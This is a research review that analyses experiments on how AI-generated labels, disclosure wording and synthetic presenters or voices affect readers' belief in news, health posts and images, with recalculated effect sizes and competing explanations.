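Longoni and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Half of their headlines were true, so the drop for false ones can be calculated from the published averages. In their first experiment, the AI byline lowered ratings of true headlines by 0.068 points and of false ones by about 0.084. In their second, it lowered them by 0.140 and about 0.150. Discernment therefore rose by 0.01 or 0.02 points on a four-point scale, which is too little to matter.

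Altay and Gilardi's "False" labels lowered belief in false headlines and had no detectable effect on belief in the unlabelled true ones, which is what lawmakers want from AI labels. The gap in belief between true and false headlines therefore widened to roughly 1.9 points. This suggests that a platform that already knows a post is false helps readers much more by labelling it false than by labelling it AI-generated. But someone has to check the post first, and AI labels are attractive largely because platforms can apply them without checking whether a post is true.

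### A Chinese experiment in which false posts gained

Lin and Zhang found that their label raised belief in misleading posts and lowered belief in accurate ones. They had predicted the opposite because they expected the label to make people careful.

The study's material came from the Science Rumour Debunking Platform, a site run by the China Association for Science and Technology. GPT-4 turned each debunking article into a post that either kept the correct information or repeated the rumour, and two researchers checked the results. The final eight posts were about foods that might cause cancer, washing food, heart health and eye disease. Between March and May 2024, 433 people recruited through the Chinese survey platform Credamo rated all eight, knowing that some were wrong. The red label read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

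The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.209 points on the five-point scale, or 5.2% of its range, which is close to the penalties in Britain and the United States. The figure for misleading posts is easy to misread. Lin and Zhang quote a coefficient of −0.922 beside that finding, but it is the interaction term, which measures how far the label's effect on misleading posts differs from its effect on accurate ones. The effect on misleading posts alone is

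0.922 − 0.209 = 0.713

The paper's separate test of the label's overall effect confirms this. Its result matches an average rise of 0.25 points, which is the average of a 0.713 gain and a 0.209 loss. The next table gives each average relative to accurate posts with the label.

| | No label | AI label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate posts | +0.209 | 0 | −0.209 |
| Misleading posts | −0.626 | +0.087 | +0.713 |
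| Discernment | 0.835 | −0.087 | −0.922 |

Without the label, people rated accurate posts 0.835 points above misleading ones. With it, they rated misleading posts slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

A gain of 0.713 points is 18% of the scale's range, while the word "False" lowered belief by 12% of the range in Altay and Gilardi's experiment. It would be surprising if a red notice about AI raised belief in a rumour by more than an explicit warning lowers it, so the result needs an explanation and a replication.

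Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see AI as objective and unbiased, so a rumour that sounds factual gains authority from the label. In their account, readers also see AI as competent but cold, so the label takes some of the appeal from an accurate post, which depends on good explanation and a sense of human expertise. Lin and Zhang add that public attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West, which might explain why Western studies had not found the effect.

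A simpler possibility is that the label just made people less sure, though this is an inference from the design and not a claim in the paper. The misleading posts selected in the pretest had scored below 3, the middle of the scale, and the accurate posts had scored above it. People who lose confidence in their judgement will give scores closer to 3. Scores would then rise for misleading posts and fall for accurate ones, even if nobody thought that AI was objective.

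A drift to the midpoint of the scale could explain only part of the rise in misleading posts' scores. If accurate posts scored at least 3.5 without a label in the main experiment, as they did in the pretest, misleading posts scored at least 2.66, since the gap was 0.835. A drift to the midpoint could then have raised them by at most 0.34, less than half of the actual gain. With the label, misleading posts matched accurate ones at about 3.3 or higher, which is above the midpoint.

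The results by readers' attitudes to AI also count against the idea that the label works by creating doubt. If it did, people who dislike AI should become the least sure, and rumours should gain the most credibility among them. On the food posts, the label instead raised the credibility of rumours by 1.42 points among people with the least negative attitudes and by only 0.69 among those with the most negative. Accurate posts lost 0.19 points in the first group and 0.44 in the second.

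These findings fit better with readers rating AI in general instead of the text itself. If so, and this is again an inference, each labelled post gets roughly the credibility that the reader grants to AI, whether or not the post is true. Among people who think well of AI, that level is close to what an accurate post would get without a label, so the label makes rumours much more credible and accurate posts slightly less credible. People who think badly of AI give both kinds a lower score. This explanation is close to Lin and Zhang's idea of AI as an objective authority, but it accounts for the loss on accurate posts without a separate assumption about coldness. Researchers could test it by asking people beforehand how reliable they think AI text is, then checking whether their ratings of labelled posts move towards that answer.

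The size of the gain also rests on only two misleading posts per topic. The label raised ratings of the misleading food posts by 1.05 points on average. If the overall gain is 0.713, the gain for the disease posts was only about 0.37. Lin and Zhang found no sign that particular posts drove the result, but they acknowledge that they could hardly have detected this with so few posts. About 85% of the participants had a university degree, and more than half were in their twenties.

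### The same panel, no effect

A second Chinese experiment found no such effect. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility*, also recruited through Credamo, in April 2024, and analysed answers from 800 people. Each participant read an accurate and an inaccurate news item and an accurate and an inaccurate advertisement, all about health or food. Half of the participants saw a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI" below each text. The table shows average message credibility on a seven-point scale, based on questions about accuracy, authenticity and believability.

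| Text | AI label | No label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advertisement | 4.952 | 5.045 | −0.093 |
| Accurate news item | 5.687 | 5.761 | −0.074 |
| Inaccurate advertisement | 3.520 | 3.571 | −0.051 |
| Inaccurate news item | 4.586 | 4.560 | +0.026 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Discernment was 1.34 without the label and 1.27 with it. The confidence interval for this 0.07-point fall, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from a rise of 0.13 to a fall of 0.27, so Li and Yang's data are compatible with a fall of up to 2.2% of the full range of discernment scores. The fall in Lin and Zhang's experiment was 11.5%, and sampling error cannot explain the gap between the two results.

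The average drop across all four texts was 0.05 points, or 0.8% of the range, with an interval that reaches 3.1%. Li and Yang could therefore have missed a small penalty like those in Britain and the United States, but not a collapse in discernment.

Their data show a weak version of Lin and Zhang's result. The label made people 0.18 points less willing to share accurate texts and 0.10 points more willing to share inaccurate ones. The difference between these effects was the only statistically significant result among twelve tests that involved the label. In twelve independent tests, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in eleven.

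Differences in design may explain the rest. Lin and Zhang's participants saw labelled and unlabelled posts in the same session and could compare them, while Li and Yang showed each person only one kind. Li and Yang's accurate texts were real news and advertisements written by people, so the label on them was wrong, though participants did not know that. Li and Yang also recruited everyone who saw labels before anyone who did not, so the two groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The studies drew on the same panel in the same country and spring, yet one found a large effect and the other found none, so a publisher should not expect labels to make rumours more believable. Neither study found any sign that labels make readers more careful.

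### Images and the claims beside them

Readers can't tell from an AI label on an image whether the accompanying claim is true, because an AI image can illustrate a true claim and a genuine photograph can illustrate a false one. In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, with six posts for each combination of image (AI-generated or human-made) and claim (true or false). One AI image accompanied the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the series *Wednesday*, and another accompanied the false claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham.

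Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a third group, the researchers deliberately got the labeling wrong on two of every six posts.

The team found that people relied on the label, meaning they treated it as a sign that a claim was false. They rejected more labelled claims and accepted more unlabelled ones, whether or not the claims were true. If the labels had instead made people more careful in general, judgements of all 24 posts should have improved. If people had looked harder only at labelled posts, judgements of those should have improved.

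Participants recognised a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not, a small gain of the kind lawmakers hope for. In the team's model, labels raised the odds of judging these posts correctly by about a quarter. They lowered the odds by about a fifth for true claims with AI images, so they increased doubt about true and false claims almost equally. Labels also lowered the odds by about 14% for false claims with human-made images, which people believed more often when labels were in use. Judgements of true claims with human-made images did not clearly change.

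To see whether participants had become better judges, the team used signal detection theory, which separates skill from general suspicion. Skill, or sensitivity, is

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where H is the share of true claims that a person believes, FA is the share of false claims that she believes, and z converts a share into its position on a normal curve. Response bias, written c, is −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)], and a higher value means that she is quicker to call things false. The reader of the 100 posts, who believes 57% of true posts and 34% of false ones, has a d′ of 0.59 and a c of 0.12. After an equal loss of four points her d′ is 0.60, which is practically unchanged, but her c has risen to 0.22. She is no better at telling true from false, only more suspicious.

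In the experiment, d′ was 0.47 in the group without labels and 0.41 in the two groups that saw them. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, so the safest reading is that labels did not help. Response bias did not differ between the groups with and without labels. The labels moved suspicion from one set of posts to another but left the total about the same. Confidence did not change, which is further evidence, at least for images, against the idea that labels mainly make people unsure.

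Participants whose labels included deliberate errors still believed labelled claims less, and on average they did no worse than the group with correct labels. Of the participants who saw labels, 75.7% said they would like the same ones on real platforms.

Relying on the label did not help readers tell true claims from false ones, because the researchers chose posts so that half of the AI images accompanied true claims. On a real platform where most labelled images illustrated fabrications, relying on the label would improve people's judgements. The team had trouble finding true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites and had to write new captions for misleading posts instead. That is weak evidence of how common true posts with AI images are, since fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods.

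In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in the claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Every image was AI-generated and misleading, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, so we cannot tell from these results whether the labels helped people recognize false claims or made them doubt true ones as well.

Studies that included true claims had conflicting results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels on AI images lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. But in the two experiments of *It Works When It Works*, also on political images, labels made people think humans were less involved in making a picture and did not affect how true they thought it was. People can evidently take a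 label as information about the picture alone. When they also apply it to the claim, they believe correct advice less if, for example, a health agency illustrates it with a labelled AI picture.

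## What readers infer from the label, and how wording changes it

When a newspaper adds an AI label to its report on the Mill Street bridge, the facts stay the same, so any loss of belief has to come from what readers conclude from the label. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that a label offers no evidence about the item and only puts it in a category. Researchers have proposed several things that readers might infer from the category "AI". A publisher can correct readers who wrongly picture a newsroom without people, but a correction will achieve little if readers simply dislike AI.

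### A newsroom without people

Altay and Gilardi used their second experiment to test whether people mark down labelled headlines because they imagine that AI did all the work. Participants judged 10 headlines, after reading that some might be AI-generated and that any such headlines would carry a label. One group then saw no labels, and another saw labels with no explanation. Three more groups saw the labels after reading a definition of "AI-generated":

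- **Polishing:** a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI made the text clearer and fitted it to the outlet's style.
- **First draft:** a journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a draft from sources that the journalist supplied.
- **Full automation:** AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

Participants answered a question about their definition and then read it again, so few can have missed it. The table shows how much the label changed ratings of AI headlines compared with the group that saw no labels. The ratings combine accuracy and willingness to share, both on six-point scales. Altay and Gilardi report the figures for the unexplained label and for full automation, and the other two were calculated by subtraction from their published comparisons.

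| Meaning that participants were given | Effect of the label |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| Polishing | about +0.04 |
| First draft | about +0.01 |
| Full automation | −0.08 |

An unexplained label lowered ratings about as much as a label that participants knew to mean full automation. The penalty disappeared when the label was defined as meaning that AI had only drafted or polished the text. The margin of error is about 0.08 points, so a small penalty could remain for AI drafts, but it would be below 2% of the scale's range. The evidence is firmer for polishing than for drafting, because among the Americans only the polishing definition clearly improved on the unexplained label.

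At the end of the experiment, participants said what they thought "AI-generated" usually means for a headline. Those who had read no definition agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale) and least that it had chosen the topic (3.29). This suggests that readers are bothered more by AI writing an article than by AI choosing its topic. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the full-automation definition included both.

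The same assumption could explain penalties in other experiments. Longoni and colleagues, like Toff and Simon, told participants that the AI worked with little or no human involvement, so their labels resembled the harshest definition. Toff and Simon's list of sources may have softened the label's effect by pointing to human reporting. In their review, Liçenji and Hoxha also found scepticism more likely when a notice implied full automation and gave no information about oversight.

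However, some people rate text lower even when they know that AI only helped. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins ran a preregistered experiment with 547 people and found a penalty for both AI-assisted and wholly AI-written messages. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an email study by Liu and colleagues in which trust fell as the stated role of AI rose from none to partial help to full authorship. Correcting readers who wrongly assume full automation may therefore not remove all of their objection.

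### Machines as objective judges

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people treat machines as objective. It predicts that an AI label should raise belief, but most experiments have found the opposite. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, describe how scholars of automated journalism have used the heuristic. Researchers explained lower credibility ratings for computer-written news by suggesting that people see machines as artificial, and explained findings of no difference by suggesting that people see machines as objective.

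Researchers can explain a credibility penalty with one mental shortcut and its absence with another, so they can account for almost any result after the fact. A better test measures how strongly each person holds the belief behind a shortcut, then checks whether believers respond differently. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) took this approach with fact-checks, where a reputation for objectivity ought to help most. Fact-checks credited to AI were no more effective than those credited to humans, even among people who strongly believed that machines are objective. Explaining how the fact-checkers had worked was more useful, because it narrowed the partisan gap in how credible people found them.

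The strongest evidence for the heuristic is still Lin and Zhang's finding that a label made health rumours more believable, but Li and Yang did not find that effect in the same survey panel. Some readers probably do trust machines more because they see them as neutral, but in most of the news experiments this has not been enough to offset whatever lowers the ratings.

### Dislike of AI itself

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human work over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well. It predicts that readers will penalize text labeled as AI-written regardless of its quality, and several results fit this prediction. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), 599 Swiss participants rated articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI, or written entirely by AI. Before learning which kind they had read, participants gave the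 three kinds similar ratings for credibility, readability and expertise, so a worse reading experience can't explain any reluctance they had to read AI-written news.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) also cites work by Zhang and Gosline in which people rated AI-written advertisements above human ones, but disclosure reduced the advantage. In a study by Rae that it cites, a label did not change trust in the quality of the writing, but people judged the writer who had used AI to be less qualified and to have made less effort. Some of what researchers call distrust of AI may therefore be disapproval of a person who seems to have taken a short cut. If so, a label on a news story would affect readers' opinions of the reporter more than their belief in the story.

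Readers who complain that a book is "AI-generated" don't always mean that a machine wrote it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 reviews with one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. Without being prompted by a label, reviewers accused the book of AI authorship in 4.4% of these reviews. These reviewers complained about shallow content much more than other critical reviewers did, by 0.90 standard deviations. Some had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or leftover text from a chatbot. Others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic writing.

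If newspaper readers read this second meaning into a label, they will expect even a careful story to be padded. Dibia sampled unhappy customers, so his figures are weak evidence of how common the association is among the public.

Attitudes to AI also differ between countries. Altay and Gilardi cite a survey by Epstein and colleagues in which Americans said they would feel negatively about people who share AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively. The penalties measured in the United States and Britain may therefore not predict well how readers in Mexico or Brazil would react.

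In the definitions experiment, participants seem to have minded AI replacing a journalist much more than a journalist using AI as a tool. Aversion to AI alone does not explain the results, because someone who objects to AI on principle should also object to AI polishing, and on average participants did not.

### Human and AI items side by side

In the first experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 389 Americans rated ten Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Half believed that the hosts had written their own profiles. The other half watched a ten-second video of an AI system turning a host's Facebook page into a profile, and were reminded by a label on every profile that the system had written it. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether each host would keep a clean and safe home, care about their needs and deal with them honestly. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups.

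In two later experiments, the team told participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the others. Participants now trusted hosts less if a label credited the profile to AI or if they suspected that AI had written it. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect. Participants also tended to agree on which profiles looked machine-made, although people had written all of them, so they apparently shared a mistaken idea of what AI text looks like.

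Dislike of AI does not easily explain this, because it should have lowered trust most when AI had supposedly written every profile. A likelier explanation, though Jakesch and colleagues did not test it directly, is that guests can learn something about a host from the label only when some hosts use AI and others don't. If the website writes every profile, guests can't judge a host's character from the use of AI. If some hosts write their own, a guest may wonder why this one didn't bother.

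News experiments partly support the effect. In Longoni and colleagues' study, the gap between human and AI reporters was almost twice as large when participants saw both kinds of tag. But the gap remained when they saw only one kind, and Wang and colleagues found a penalty when participants saw a single article. The Airbnb study differs in that guests judged whether a person was trustworthy, while news readers judged whether a claim was accurate. Readers also probably expect a journalist to have written the news, so they can compare a labelled story with that expectation even when they see no human-written story.

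*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) uses "replicant effect" more loosely, to mean any loss of trust when someone suspects AI, and lists chats, online dating and email as settings for it. The original, narrower finding leads to a testable prediction that the penalty for labeled news should shrink if most stories carried a label, because each label would reveal less.

### The word in the label

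If readers react to how much of the work they think AI did, the choice of word should matter. Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider tested this in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), an experiment with 415 people published in *Journalism*, by comparing content labelled "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced". According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, participants found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those with either of the other labels. This fits the definitions experiment, since "generated" suggests that no person was the main author, while the other two words suggest that a person was in charge.

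Other changes of wording seem to matter little. The penalty persisted when Altay and Gilardi changed the label from "Article generated by Artificial Intelligence" in their first experiment to "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" in their second. They note that Longoni and colleagues found effects of similar size with "written by an AI reporter". None of these phrases mentions a human contribution, so readers could infer the same thing from each.

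*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment with 997 people. Crediting an article to AI alone, or to a human and AI together, did not significantly change ratings of credibility, readability or usefulness compared with a human byline. Sahebi and colleagues, however, found a penalty for both full AI authorship and AI assistance, and Merle and colleagues found a difference between the two. The experiments used different texts and kinds of disclosure, so it is unclear which feature explains the disagreement.

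The stated reason for using AI can matter as well as the amount. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment by Li and Lu on generated news images. People responded better when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it gave lower costs as the reason or gave a plain disclaimer. They still trusted the publisher less than when it used a photograph.

An honest newspaper can choose the label that reduces trust least only if that label accurately describes how its staff work. If ChatGPT drafted the bridge story from the council's minutes, "AI-influenced" would understate its role, and readers who later learned this would have reason to distrust the next notice.

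### What longer notices did

Readers say they want more than a one-word label. In *Transparency is more than a label* (2026), 21 people in focus groups asked for notices that were clear, visible and detailed. In earlier research by Trusting News, an American organisation that helps journalists earn trust, 94% of people wanted newsrooms to be open about using AI. Most also wanted to know why journalists had used it and whether a human had reviewed the result.

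Prajod and colleagues tested whether giving readers this detail protects trust. Each participant read four articles without a notice, then two more sets of four with either one-line or detailed notices. The team recruited 40 people but analysed 34, because six had not noticed or read a notice in at least one session. Judging by the published averages, 16 saw one-line notices and 18 saw detailed ones. Trust scores are the sum of three ratings and range from 3 to 15.

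| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the outlet | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

One-line notices did not visibly reduce trust. Detailed notices lowered trust in lifestyle articles by 0.76 points, or 6% of the range, but had no such effect on political articles. Subscriptions fell most clearly after detailed notices about heavy use of AI, when only 4 of 18 people subscribed. After detailed notices about light use, 6 of the same 18 subscribed, and those two extra subscribers were enough that the result did not differ significantly from the session without notices.

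The order of the sessions is also a problem, because the articles without a notice always came first. Tiredness, boredom or practice could have caused some of the change that seems to come from the notices. In interviews, eight participants said they had spent a token to see a source because they had reached the last article. The comparison between one-line and detailed notices is less affected, since both came in the later sessions, but each group had fewer than 20 people. Still, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed notices, so stated preference did not predict which notice would protect trust.

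Trusting News worked on a larger scale, with the journalism researcher Benjamin Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms put notices on real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Of the respondents, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. Almost half felt positive about the information in the notice and 32% felt negative, so many people must have approved of being told without trusting the story more.

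These readers chose to answer, and the survey had no comparison group. It also asked them to estimate their own change of mind, which people tend to overestimate, as Altay and Gilardi's participants did. The results are better evidence of how engaged readers feel about AI than of how much a notice reduces belief.

Two experiments on the Prolific panel compared labels with different wording. In the first, 3,995 Americans read one of four stories from an invented outlet. Some saw no label, some saw a label stating that no AI had been used, and the rest saw one of four AI notices of increasing length. The shortest stated only that AI had been used. The second added how the newsroom had used it, the third added that a human had reviewed the work, and the fourth added why the newsroom had chosen to use it.

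Each added detail restored some of the confidence in the outlet that was lost when the label mentioned AI, but confidence remained highest among people who saw no label or the "no AI" label. People who knew a lot about how journalism works had the most confidence without a label and the least with one, and the added detail also raised their confidence. People who distrusted the news in general had little confidence in the outlet whatever they read.

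The full-automation explanation doesn't predict one result from the first experiment. People trusted the outlet slightly less when it had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents, and those drops were statistically significant. Trust also fell on average when AI wrote a first draft, but that drop could have been chance. If readers were reacting mainly to how much a machine had written, drafting should have lowered trust the most. Transcription and document analysis are part of gathering evidence, and readers may care who does that as much as who writes the sentences. Trusting News does not report a direct test of the difference between these uses, so that difference could also be due to chance.

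The second experiment, with 2,008 people, used real stories from USA TODAY and Swiss Info, named the outlets and linked to their AI policies. AI translation made almost no difference to trust, and AI summaries lowered it slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Known names and written policies may have reassured people. But some notices appeared only when readers moved the cursor over an icon, and 44% of people noticed those, compared with more than 80% for notices beside or below the article. The experiment therefore gives only limited evidence that the wording worked.

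### Why a definition worked and longer notices did not

Altay and Gilardi removed the penalty with two sentences of explanation. Trusting News used a paragraph and only reduced it, and Prajod and colleagues found lower ratings with the longest notices. These results probably differ partly because the added text gave readers different information.

People who had pictured AI writing the whole article learned from the polishing definition that a journalist had chosen the topic and written the text. Prajod and colleagues' detailed notices also mentioned human review, but they listed more tasks for AI than the one-line versions. For light use, the one-line notice mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed one mentioned structure, language and suggestions for checking facts. Anyone who had imagined a spelling check after reading the short notice would have learned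 from the long one that AI had done more. The experiment therefore changed the apparent role of AI along with the length of the notice.

It seems plausible from these studies that detail helps when it describes less AI use than readers would otherwise assume, and hurts when it describes more. Readers who see only "AI-generated" assume a lot of AI use, so detail can lower their estimate considerably. Those who see "with the help of an AI tool" assume less. Readers who see no notice mostly assume that a person wrote the text, so any mention of AI can only raise their estimate. This would explain why Trusting News found that long notices did better than short ones but worse than none.

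Participants also received the information in different ways. Altay and Gilardi's participants read the definition before any headline, answered a question about it and read it again. That explanation came from researchers, who had no story to defend, whereas readers of a newsroom's notice have to rely on the newsroom's own account of its supervision. Readers who already doubt the newsroom may doubt the notice too, which fits the finding that detail made no difference for people who distrusted the news.

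The timing of disclosure also matters. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, an AI byline above the article had no significant effect, but revealing hidden use of AI afterwards lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. A notice at the start lowered the message's credibility, and people retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept more of its credibility than when people learned about the AI later. The lower retention is a particular worry for health agencies, because people can forget advice they would have believed.

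Finally, the teams asked about different things. Altay and Gilardi measured whether people believed headlines and would share them, and found no change in general trust in the news. Trusting News measured confidence in the outlet. Prajod and colleagues combined ratings of fairness, bias and accuracy and added a decision about money. A definition could restore belief in a headline without restoring confidence in its publisher. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2026) reports an experiment with 820 people in which crediting AI had no significant effect on nine of eleven outcomes, but people found news credited to humans more authentic and more trustworthy. The choice of question can matter a great deal, as results varied even between measures of the same outcome.

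To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to vary the notice's length and the amount of AI work separately, and ask readers about both the story and the outlet. For the bridge report, one group might read "AI was used in this story," and another "Our reporter attended the meeting and wrote this story; AI corrected the grammar." A third would read a longer notice that describes the same grammar check and adds an address for corrections. If the second and third groups rated the story as highly as people who saw no notice, publishers would know that the content of a notice matters more than its length.

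### Whether familiarity shrinks the penalty

The penalty was smaller among people who had read Wang and colleagues' introduction to generative AI, and everyday experience of AI may have the same effect. There is some support for this in the Trusting News survey, where more than 40% of readers who used AI at least weekly said the notice made them more likely to trust the story, compared with 30% of all respondents. However, people who like AI are more likely to use it, so the difference may come from their attitudes rather than their experience. The age differences also count against a simple effect of familiarity. Younger readers used AI more often, yet 31% of those under 35 were much less trusting after the notice, compared with 20% of those aged 55 or over.

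The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect a rapid change. Merle and colleagues were surprised by how little AI literacy, or people's understanding of AI, influenced how credible they found labelled messages. In the book reviews that Dibia collected in February and March 2026, 13 of the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI (35%) accused the book of AI authorship, compared with under 6% in every other category. These readers presumably know the technology well, but the category also had many self-published titles, and some of the accusations were probably right. Familiarity with AI may teach people to recognise poor AI writing as well as to accept the tool.

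Surveys don't show the rise in comfort with AI news that familiarity ought to produce, either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites a 2025 survey in which 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news made by a mixture of AI and people. Both figures were lower in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, but the two surveys described both kinds of news differently, so the results can't establish a fall.

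Altay and Gilardi expect the penalty to depend on what people see AI used for, growing if they come to associate AI news with deception and shrinking if they come to associate it with routine help for reporters. Almost all the participants in Prajod and colleagues' interviews already believed that journalists use AI, and said they were fine with it for rephrasing and restructuring text. Familiarity may already have reduced the penalty, at least for that kind of editing, although people can accept a practice in an interview and still trust a labelled story a little less.

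## AI news presenters and AI images

Readers usually cannot tell ChatGPT's writing from a reporter's, so the text experiments mostly measured reactions to the label. Viewers of an AI news presenter, however, may notice a stiff mouth or a flat voice before anyone tells them about AI. They may therefore believe the broadcaster less because the presenter seems odd, because the station discloses the use of AI, or for both reasons.

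### Separating the notice from the face and voice

A radio station could report a bridge closure by recording one script in three versions: one with its usual newsreader, one with a synthetic voice, and one with the same synthetic voice after a sentence saying that AI produced it. The difference in credibility between the newsreader and the unannounced synthetic voice is the effect of the voice. The difference between the two synthetic recordings is the disclosure penalty. A researcher who compares only the newsreader with the announced synthetic voice measures both effects together and cannot separate them.

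Most studies have compared only two of these recordings, so the evidence on the voice and the evidence on the notice come from different studies. Reviews of written news are little help here. Liçenji and Hoxha found no consistent AI penalty, but they searched for terms such as "automated journalism", "byline" and "label", not for presenters, anchors or voices.

### Odd faces and voices

In September 2023, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues showed 365 Americans a video lesson of about seven and a half minutes on viruses, including measles and Zika (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026). Participants saw either the original recording of an actor or a version with the same script and a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. They rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, authentic and believable the video was. The researchers did not vary how the videos were labelled.

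The synthetic versions lowered message credibility by an amount the team calls subtle but measurable, and they made the presenter seem less vivid. People learned about as much from them as from the recording. In the public health experiment, by contrast, an opening notice about AI reduced how much people retained.

Some of the loss in credibility may have nothing to do with AI. In another of the team's experiments, 333 people watched part of the same recording, either untouched or with a faint double image over it, a fault chosen because it would not look like an attempt to deceive. The double image also lowered credibility. Wegmann and colleagues had expected synthetic faces and voices to lower credibility in the same way, by making the video harder to follow, but participants found the synthetic versions as easy to follow as the recording. Suspicion is a likelier reason the synthetic versions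 lost credibility, though the design cannot confirm it. The software also matters, because the synthetic face was a 256-by-256-pixel animated portrait pasted into the video, well below the quality a broadcaster could use in 2026.

Kim, Xu and Merrill (2022), in *Man vs. machine*, found a similar gap for radio news read by an older kind of computer voice. They played 146 American students a segment on preparing for severe weather, read by a professional newscaster or by "Samantha", a text-to-speech voice on Mac computers. The professional scored 5.58 for credibility on a seven-point scale and the computer voice 5.18, a gap of 0.40 points, or 6.7% of the range (interval roughly 1 to 12%). Students who heard the computer voice were just as willing to look for more information or to take steps such as downloading a tornado warning app. Students rated the credibility of whichever newscaster they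 heard, so the study measured source credibility and not whether they believed the advice.

Listeners now find synthetic voices much harder to spot. Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) describes a blind test in which the research company Crowd React Media played two station announcements to 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45. Half heard a professional voice actor and half heard an AI version. Of those who heard the actor, 59% thought the voice was human, as did 55% of those who heard the AI. With groups this size, chance could produce that difference. The two voices also scored within a few points of each other on credibility, authenticity and likability, and none of those gaps was statistically significant. The scripts promoted a gas card giveaway and reminded listeners of Mother's Day, so the test did not measure whether listeners would believe a news report.

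Faces and video are harder to get right, and human editing seems to help. *Audience evaluations of news videos made with various levels of automation* describes an experiment in which 4,200 British consumers of online news watched short videos on 14 stories. Some videos were human-made, some were partly automated and then edited by people, and some were highly automated. Lacroix, writing for City, University of London, reports that viewers liked the highly automated videos significantly less than the human-made ones, but liked the partly automated ones about as much. The experiment tested automated video production rather than AI presenters, and these results are about how much viewers liked the videos, not whether they believed them.

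Xue, Li and Jin (2022), in *What Do You Think of AI?*, found that audiences were most attracted to female AI anchors that did not look human but spoke with humanlike voices. The study measured attractiveness and willingness to watch, not credibility. The result suggests that a station could avoid an almost-human face, and the flaws that come with it, without putting viewers off.

### When the audience knows

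*Voices of Authority?!* (Hebbel-Seeger, 2026) tested the effect of disclosure alone, using a five-and-a-half-minute podcast that Google's NotebookLM had generated from an academic text. Hebbel-Seeger told one group that AI had made the episode and let the other assume that the two hosts were people. The 60 listeners then rated the hosts' trustworthiness and expertise, their own confidence in the content, and how much it needed checking.

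Of the four ratings, only the need to check the content differed significantly between the groups. Even if none of the ratings really differed, at least one would look significant almost one time in five. The direction is also unclear. Hebbel-Seeger writes that listeners who knew about the AI saw less need for checking, but the averages in his table show more need on its stated scale, where 1 means "fully agree". The experiment has the right design, but with about 30 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, four times the penalty in the British experiment on written news. The listeners came from the personal networks of student assistants, and 52 of the 60 said they knew generative AI well.

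The radio test was much larger, and its organisers told listeners afterwards whether they had heard an actor or an AI. Among those who had heard the actor, 48% then felt more favourable towards the announcement and 4% less. Among those who had heard the AI, 25% felt more favourable and 20% less, and most did not change their view. The AI voice did much worse than the human one, with a net gain of 5 points against 44, but learning that it was AI did almost no harm on balance compared with how the same listeners had felt before they were told.

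Listeners also expected to mind AI voices more than they did. In the whole sample, 33% said they would feel less favourable towards a station that used them, but only 20% of those who had heard one felt worse about the clip. Those who objected mostly complained about honesty, not the sound. One wrote, "It feels like the station is lying to listeners". Listeners learned that the voice was AI only after hearing the clip, so a notice at the start might have led to fewer such complaints.

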